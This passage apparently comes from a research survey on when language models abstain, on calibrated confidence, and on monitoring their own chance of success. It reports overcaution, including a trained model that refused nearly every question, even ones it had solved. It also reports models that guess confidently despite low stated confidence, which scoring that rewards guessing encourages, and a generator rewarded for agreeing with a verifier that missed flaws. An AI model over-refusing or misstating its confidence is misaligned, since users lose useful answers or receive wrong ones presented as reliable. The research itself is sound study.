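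In a more extreme failure, training a model to abstain can make it abstain on almost every question. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With penalties below 2.34, the trained model kept answering. With four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of the test problems, including every one it had previously solved in eight out of eight tries. Chow's threshold for this penalty is about 0.9, so the model should have kept answering the problems it had solved every time. It had learned one policy for all questions, based roughly on its average accuracy, instead of deciding whether to abstain on each question.

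*TIAR* (2026) proposes adjusting the reward for abstaining on each question. During training, the model attempts a question several times, and the reward for abstaining depends on how many attempts succeed: +1 if all of them fail, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed. Abstaining is therefore rewarded most when every attempt is wrong. With fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being correct on every question.

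### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. They need a set of questions with known answers that resemble the questions the system will receive.

Suppose an operator runs the complete system on 999 such questions and notes the score of every wrong answer it would return. The operator wants at most 5% of future questions to get a wrong answer. The method sets the threshold at the 50th highest of these scores, and the system withholds any answer that doesn't beat it. (With fewer than 50 wrong answers, it needs no threshold.)

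This works if the 999 questions and the next one come from the same source in random order, because the next one is then equally likely to take any place among the 1,000. The system returns a wrong answer to it only if that answer is among the 50 highest-scoring wrong answers of the 1,000, which has a chance of at most 50/1,000. The argument holds for any verifier, and a bad one only makes the system withhold more right answers.

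The guarantee depends on the new questions being like the old ones and the system staying the same. Replacing the model or raising N from 1 to 32 invalidates the threshold. Moon shows how badly a calibrated threshold can transfer, although the method was simpler than a conformal one. Moon used questions from one trivia dataset to convert each model's assessment of its own answer into a probability of being right, then applied that conversion to another trivia dataset. At a threshold of 0.75, this scored worse than telling the model to answer or say "I abstain".

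*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) is one of several works that apply the conformal approach to language models. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses adversarial bandits, a framework in which a system keeps adjusting to feedback on its decisions and questions need not come from a fixed source.

Even when its assumptions hold, the basic guarantee only limits wrong answers to 5% of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. If the system answers only one question in ten, half of its answers could be wrong. The limit is also an average over easy and hard questions. If the model can never solve 5% of the questions, the system could return a wrong answer to every one of them and still meet the limit.

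### Aletheia on the FirstProof problems

Both versions of Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia returned no answer on four of the ten FirstProof problems, and Feng and colleagues describe this self-filtering as a key design principle. They consider unreliability the main obstacle to using AI in research mathematics. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more accurate, because experts have little time to check them.

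Checking a solution can take a lot of expert effort. In their evaluation, Feng and colleagues asked at least two academic mathematicians about each problem. They needed seven for one solution to problem 8. Five judged it correct, and two said it lacked sufficient detail.

If we count that solution as correct, one version was right on four of the six problems it answered and the other on five of six. Together they were right nine times out of twelve, and at that rate a returned solution is worth having unless a wrong one does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. The published result of six problems solved out of ten uses the better of the two versions' solutions for each problem, as chosen by people with the expertise to judge them. A user without that expertise would have had two conflicting solutions to some problems.

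Problem 7 took the most computation, about ten times more than any earlier case, partly because the agents needed more rounds to pass their internal verifier. One version solved it correctly, but the other's solution had a critical flaw. One problem is weak evidence, but this result fits the pattern that answers accepted after many rejections are less reliable.

These assessments come from Google's own evaluation. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers treated the first ten problems as an informal experiment and didn't grade the solutions, but they tested and graded four systems on the second batch.

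### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate measures the single-sample version of the problem with all-wrong sets, because the model returns a wrong answer when it has produced no right one.

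The rates differ widely. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low rate of guessing doesn't make a model useful. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and in an earlier edition of the results, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in that edition, 67%, and a net score (roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 43. That implies about 24% wrong answers and 9% refusals, so the model guessed on roughly seven in ten of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. It still had one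 of the best net scores because it answered so many questions correctly.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest. Per 100 questions, the first gives 10 more right answers and about 22 more wrong ones. The second is better if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

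### Does accuracy scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because the usual tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, Chow's threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, so over time they favour models that guess.

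Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed the argument in a version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They also tested a simple abstention method on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first, and otherwise it abstains. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published scores.

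| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with abstention | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with abstention | Abstention pays if an error costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.30 |

The last column sets the gain from a right answer at 1. For all four models, abstaining is worthwhile even if the harm from an error is only about half that gain. But abstaining would lower every model's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, so a developer competing on that leaderboard would leave it out. All four models are about a year old, but the leaderboard's scoring method hasn't changed.

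Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, for example that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. The model should then answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Benchmark designers can set the rule to ask for either best guesses or caution.

Stating the rule helps only if models can follow it, and the evidence on that is mixed. The four models in the table abstained more often when the stakes were higher. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 times the value of a right answer, and the prompt included this penalty in an equivalent form, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

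Moon's results for small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, are worse. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should lead to more abstention. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a given answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Current frontier models would probably do much better at this comparison. Still, a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is abstaining based on how likely its answer is to be right, because it may only be reacting to the word "abstain".

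Another objection is that incentives can't supply missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues accept this for pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model's rate of false statements at this stage is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling valid statements from invalid ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* replies that such errors are still avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is true, but the model must notice its uncertainty to abstain on the right questions, and scoring that rewards this doesn't guarantee that it will.

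Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks about a train doesn't say how bad a wrong answer would be, so the system has to estimate both the stakes and the chance of being right. Ordinary speech also allows more options than answering or abstaining. A system can return its best candidate and mark it as uncertain, as in "probably 275 minutes, but check the timetable", but none of the scoring rules above assigns a score to a hedged answer.

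## Monitoring whether the model can solve the problem

To decide well when to withhold an answer, a system has to estimate how likely the model is to solve the question. A verifier's judgment of one candidate doesn't provide this estimate, which matters because an accepted answer is much less likely to be right on a question the model rarely solves than on one it solves half the time.

Telling these two cases apart is a task for *metacognitive monitoring*, a system's assessment of its own progress and chance of success.

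### Monitoring and control

In 1979 the psychologist John Flavell described how people keep track of their own thinking, for example by noticing that they haven't understood a page they just read. In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished *monitoring*, which assesses how the thinking is going, from *control*, which uses that assessment to decide what to do next. A student who senses that a proof is leading nowhere is monitoring, and one who then moves on to the next question is exercising control. Either process can fail without the other. For example, a student may notice that the proof is leading nowhere but carry on with it anyway.

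For a language model, control includes abstaining, drawing more samples, asking for missing information and passing the question to another model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted which of several models would solve each problem and sent the problem to a suitable one. On the MATH dataset, this matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

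Monitoring can start before there is any candidate to check. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any attempt, a model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the change required an exact internal name that it couldn't look up. A copy of the model that saw the finished patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

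### Stated confidence

The simplest way to monitor a model is to ask it how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour and colleagues did this for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software issues that require changes to several files. Copies of the model attempting each task estimated its chance of success before, during and after the attempt.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
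| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All three models' estimates scored slightly higher before the attempt than after it, though the differences are within the margin of error.

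An operator can correct overconfidence with a set of tasks whose outcomes are known. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the estimates made after the attempt reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01, so the corrected estimates give a good idea of how many tasks will fail. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58 and they are still poor at identifying which tasks will fail.

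Estimates made during the work were better for only one of the three models, Gemini, whose AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point. GPT's stayed just above 0.5, and Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% between the first quarter and the third, but it fell slightly more on the tasks Claude went on to solve than on those it failed, so the drop is not good evidence that Claude recognised when it was stuck.

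In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The model had an even chance of being able to do each task, and it saw the result of every contract it accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit. These models are old, and newer Claude models in the study were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

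Reasoning models also express doubt without being asked. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) counted phrases such as "I'm not 100% sure" and "I think it's correct" in four models' reasoning on competition mathematics. The final answer was wrong every time doubtful phrases were more common, and right 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, when confident phrases were more common. These phrases appear to be a much better signal than the coding agents' estimates, perhaps because the models weren't asked to judge themselves, though the difference may also be due to the tasks.

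### Agreement and token probabilities

A system can also sample several answers and measure how much they disagree. One such measure is semantic entropy, which Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, include in their survey. It groups answers with the same meaning and computes

H = −Σ q log q

where q is each group's share of the samples. Eight identical answers give 0, while a 5–2–1 split gives 0.90. High entropy is a reason for doubt, but low entropy isn't strong evidence of success because the samples may share a misconception, as they did in the Bank-World task about returned payments.

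Token probabilities need only one sample. A model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and the system can combine the probabilities of the n pieces in the final answer with a geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the model writes "275" as three digits with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, C is 0.88. C measures how predictable the digits were, given what the model had already written. In a long solution, the final answer usually repeats the last line of the working, so its probability can be close to 1 even if an earlier step was wrong.

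*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model always chooses its most probable answer, its probabilities can never favour a different one. They can still indicate doubt when even the top answer has a low probability. On 7,227 trivia questions, token probabilities separated the right answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, about as well as stated confidence (0.74).

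### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while processing text. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations at the last piece of each question, and record whether the model's answer was right. They then fit

P(success) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, σ is the sigmoid, and w and b are the weights and constant that the training sets. For a new question, the probe gives an estimate before the model has written anything. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models rarely have.

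Zhang and colleagues report that such probes separated solved from unsolved competition problems with 97% to 99% accuracy. When the probes predicted failure, they stopped the reasoning early and asked for a short outline of an approach instead. This method and a version that tracked the doubtful phrases cut the amount of generated text by 63% to 94%. They caution that the probes may partly track a question's difficulty. The test also mixed problems from competitions of very different difficulty, so a probe could do well by recognising which competition a problem came from.

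Lugoloobi and colleagues got weaker results, which they averaged over separate datasets. They used a probe to predict whether a majority vote among five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, would be right. As the model reasoned for longer, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

Suppose the probe's scores for solved and unsolved questions follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.64, a threshold that catches half of the failures also flags about 31% of the successes. With a 92% success rate, the system would withhold 4 wrong answers and 28 right ones per 100 questions. A more flexible probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, which would reduce the number of right answers withheld to about 15. As a model improves and fails less often, a monitor has to be much more accurate to be worth using.

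The same study used the probe to predict directly whether all five attempts at a programming problem would fail. Its AUROC was 0.91 for a 3-billion-parameter model that succeeded on 14% of the problems, and between 0.67 and 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which succeeded on nearly 80%. A classifier given only the words of the question reached up to 0.86 for the weaker models, so much of the signal probably comes from the type of problem rather than any self-knowledge.

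A monitor can also keep updating its estimate of the chance of success while the model writes. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) makes this estimate at each point in an answer and abstains the first time the estimate falls below a threshold. If the estimate is accurate at that point, the operator can set the threshold to the value of abstaining, as in Chow's rule.

### Questions that cannot be answered

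When a question lacks the information needed to answer it, every candidate answer a model gives is wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied such mathematics problems in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. One problem asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining the operation ⊗. They prompted models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information.

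Some models correctly abstained. Others invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and gave a hallucinated answer. Liu and colleagues call another failure *cognitive fixation*. The model doesn't reach a conclusion within the 10,000-token limit, and often keeps rephrasing the problem or trying invalid approaches even after recognising that the problem has no answer.

Fixation looks like a failure of control more than of monitoring. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at the word "wait" and asked for an immediate answer, the models could abstain correctly in more than half of the fixation cases. In those cases, they had enough information to abstain but kept reasoning when they weren't interrupted.

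To use this information, Liu and colleagues trained a probe on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems and ran it while the model reasoned. If the probe's estimated chance that a problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, the system inserted a warning that information might be missing, told the model not to guess, and let it stop early. They also tried triggering this intervention based on the model's interim answers. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

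| What triggers the warning | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | Cognitive fixation | Accuracy on answerable problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
| Probe on internal activations | 60.9% | 15.7% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| One interim "I don't know" | 53.1% | 20.4% | 26.5% | 58.1% |
| Three in a row | 47.9% | 23.6% | 28.5% | 59.8% |
| "I don't know" with high token probability | 37.0% | 24.7% | 38.4% | 61.3% |

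The probe more than tripled correct abstention and lowered performance on answerable problems by one percentage point. But detection alone achieved little, because a model that has to stop without being told why tends to make up an answer. With the same probe and early stopping but no warning, correct abstention reached only 26.1%, and hallucinated answers rose to 33.4%.

The probe's advantage was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which abstained correctly on 47% of the unanswerable problems without help, 64% with the token-probability trigger and 75% with the probe. A probe that detects missing information may also not detect that a problem is beyond the model's ability, because an undefined symbol is visible in the question, while a hard but complete problem may contain nothing unusual.

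### Whether the model can fix its error

A revision loop would benefit from a signal of whether the model can repair a particular wrong answer. Kumaran and Patraucean's team looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered a trivia question, judged its answer right or wrong, and answered again. It judged 98% of its right answers to be right, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second.

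When the model replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Stated confidence didn't predict which replacements would succeed (AUROC 0.52), and combining it with token probabilities did no better than chance. A probe on the activations just after the first answer, before the researchers asked the model to check anything, reached 0.61. So the activations contain some information, absent from the model's replies, about whether it can correct a wrong answer.

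The probe's score of 0.61 means it would rank a fixable error above an unfixable one only 61% of the time, which is too unreliable for deciding when to stop revising. It scored higher for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77) and on a task of labelling how two sentences are related (0.86). But that task has only three possible labels, so a model that rejects one has two left, and choosing between them is much easier than supplying the missing fact for a trivia question.

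### Monitoring before reasoning

*Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) describes a prototype based on Flavell's theory. Llama 3.1 8B first rates a problem's difficulty from 0 to 1 without solving it. The system then sets a token limit that rises linearly from 400 at a rating of 0 to 800 at a rating of 1, and it samples more randomly for harder problems. The model picks one of 20 solution strategies, writes an answer and scores it on four criteria. If the average score is below 0.85, the cycle starts again, with at most three cycles in all.

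The prototype solved 75.4% of 659 GSM8K problems, compared with 68.4% for Self-Refine, and took about 38% longer. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from monitoring, because the prototype also had strategies that GPT-4 had compiled from GSM8K problems in earlier work, and the comparison methods didn't.

The difficulty rating controls the program's effort but never causes it to abstain. If no attempt reaches 0.85, the program returns the one with the highest average score. When all three attempts are wrong, it therefore returns the wrong answer that scored highest, as any top-score selector would.

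### Rewarding a model for admitting a bad proof

Developers can also train a model to assess its own work honestly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for mathematical proofs. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, their generator at first tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. The verifier gives the proof a score s of 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the generator's assessment includes its own score s′. If the format is correct, the reward is

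R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where m, also between 0 and 1, measures whether the flaws described in the assessment are real and justify its score. With m = 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof failed and nothing for claiming that the failed proof succeeded. A good proof still earns much more, so the generator has no incentive to write bad proofs deliberately and then admit they failed. It also has to attempt every problem, so it can't learn to abstain on everything, as the small model in *Honesty Is a Race* did.

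The verifier needs supervision too. Shao and colleagues noticed that it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but citing flaws that didn't exist. They trained a *meta-verifier* on experts' ratings of the verifier's critiques and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier gave those ratings itself, so they are weaker evidence than a fresh expert review.

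With a large computing budget, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it didn't fully solve, the generator typically identified the real faults in its proofs. Such a system can return a failed proof with a description of the gap, which is more useful to a mathematician than a wrong proof presented as correct or no answer.

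But the generator was trained to agree with the verifier, so if the verifier missed a flaw, the generator earned the highest reward for missing it too. In the last two rounds of training, automated checks replaced human labelling, and a proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no valid flaw. Shao and colleagues say the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement.

### Low confidence that does not lead to abstention

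An accurate monitor helps only if the model acts on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this with an experiment called RiskEval. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% confident when it is 100.

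The ten models barely changed their behaviour as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam for four of them, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled by the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the model's own confidence | Score, model decides | Score, threshold applied outside the model |
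| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest case of a model failing to act on its own confidence. It needed more than 90% confidence to justify answering, yet it usually answered even though its stated confidence averaged 51%. A simple program that answered only when the stated confidence exceeded the threshold would have avoided nearly all of its losses. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary scoring teaches models to guess.

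Monitoring also failed. All ten models still scored below zero with the outside threshold, so the operator would have done better by refusing every question. The models were sometimes wrong when they were more than 91% confident, and no decision rule based on stated confidence can catch those errors.

Other experiments found a much closer link between confidence and behaviour. In Barkan's contract test, models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so the decisions were not the best available. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed the confidence signal directly. They first measured how confident four models were on multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention far better than the other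 predictors they tested, such as the topic of the question.

They then measured the difference between Gemma's activations on questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and its activations on questions where that preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activations on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. Because the questions were chosen by this preference, the difference may have reflected some of the preference itself as well as confidence. In a statistical analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for most of the effect. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the result applies to models that abstain reasonably often.

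These findings are compatible with RiskEval. Moon argues that to follow a stated threshold, a model must have the option to abstain, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and apply the threshold to that probability. Kumaran and Daw's prompt encouraged abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct option. RiskEval required models to work out a threshold from a penalty and apply it, which they evidently didn't do. Moon found a similar inconsistency in small open models. On up to 40% of questions, one of these models made decisions that no fixed estimate could explain, such as abstaining at a threshold of 50% but answering at a higher one.

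### Training models to act on their confidence

Simple attempts to fix this through training have done poorly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave a model a random threshold with each training question and penalised wrong answers according to that threshold. The model gave fewer wrong answers overall but didn't adapt its behaviour to the threshold. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model at several thresholds, and it answered less often as the threshold rose, but many of its individual decisions still broke the rule it was trained on.

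Making abstention an action that the model can choose during training causes a problem of its own. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same question and reinforce the better ones. If the model abstains every time, all the attempts get the same reward and it learns nothing from the question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) favours having the model answer and report a confidence q, then rewarding both correctness and accurate confidence. The confidence part can be the Brier score, a penalty of (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

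p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected penalty with respect to the model's reported confidence q is 2(q − p), where p is its real chance of being correct. The penalty is therefore lowest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its real chance. The paper adds that correctness must carry more weight than accurate confidence. DeepSeek's reward for proofs meets that condition, with weights of 0.76 and 0.24 respectively. An outside program, rather than the model, can then apply whatever confidence threshold the user needs.

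### Shared blind spots and transfer between subjects

A monitor that uses the same model as the generator can lack the same knowledge, as Gemma did when it approved 68% of its own wrong answers. Using a different model may not help. Before the coding tasks began, the three models in Kaddour's experiment made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and those shared predictions were right 13% of the time. When the models were asked to look for bugs in the finished patches, agreement fell to 44%, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Agreement among monitors, like agreement among judges, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy.

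General ability doesn't guarantee good monitoring. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 20 models 524 questions and asked them after each answer to keep or withdraw it and to decide whether to bet on it. Ranking the models by how well these choices separated right from wrong answers largely reversed their ranking by accuracy.

In their survey, Akinrele and colleagues argue more broadly that abstention is still "a learned response pattern", not a decision based on understanding which information is missing, and that it transfers poorly between subjects. They add that training a model to refuse more can make it too cautious. The survey reports no new experiments.

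In the steering experiment, changing an internal signal of confidence changed how often the model abstained. This is the best evidence against the claim that abstention is only a learned pattern. DeepSeek's generator provides further evidence, since it could often identify the fault in a failed proof. But a learned response can still use real information about the question, and neither result shows that the response carries over to a new subject.

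The evidence on transfer mostly supports the survey. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes trained on general trivia predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than stated confidence did. However, Lugoloobi and colleagues note that the same method was much weaker on GSM8K's mathematics problems, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7. For fixability, the probes found almost unrelated directions in Gemma's activations for trivia and for sentence labelling. An operator who moves a monitor to a new subject should therefore expect to retrain it on questions from that subject and to test it on questions the model fails.
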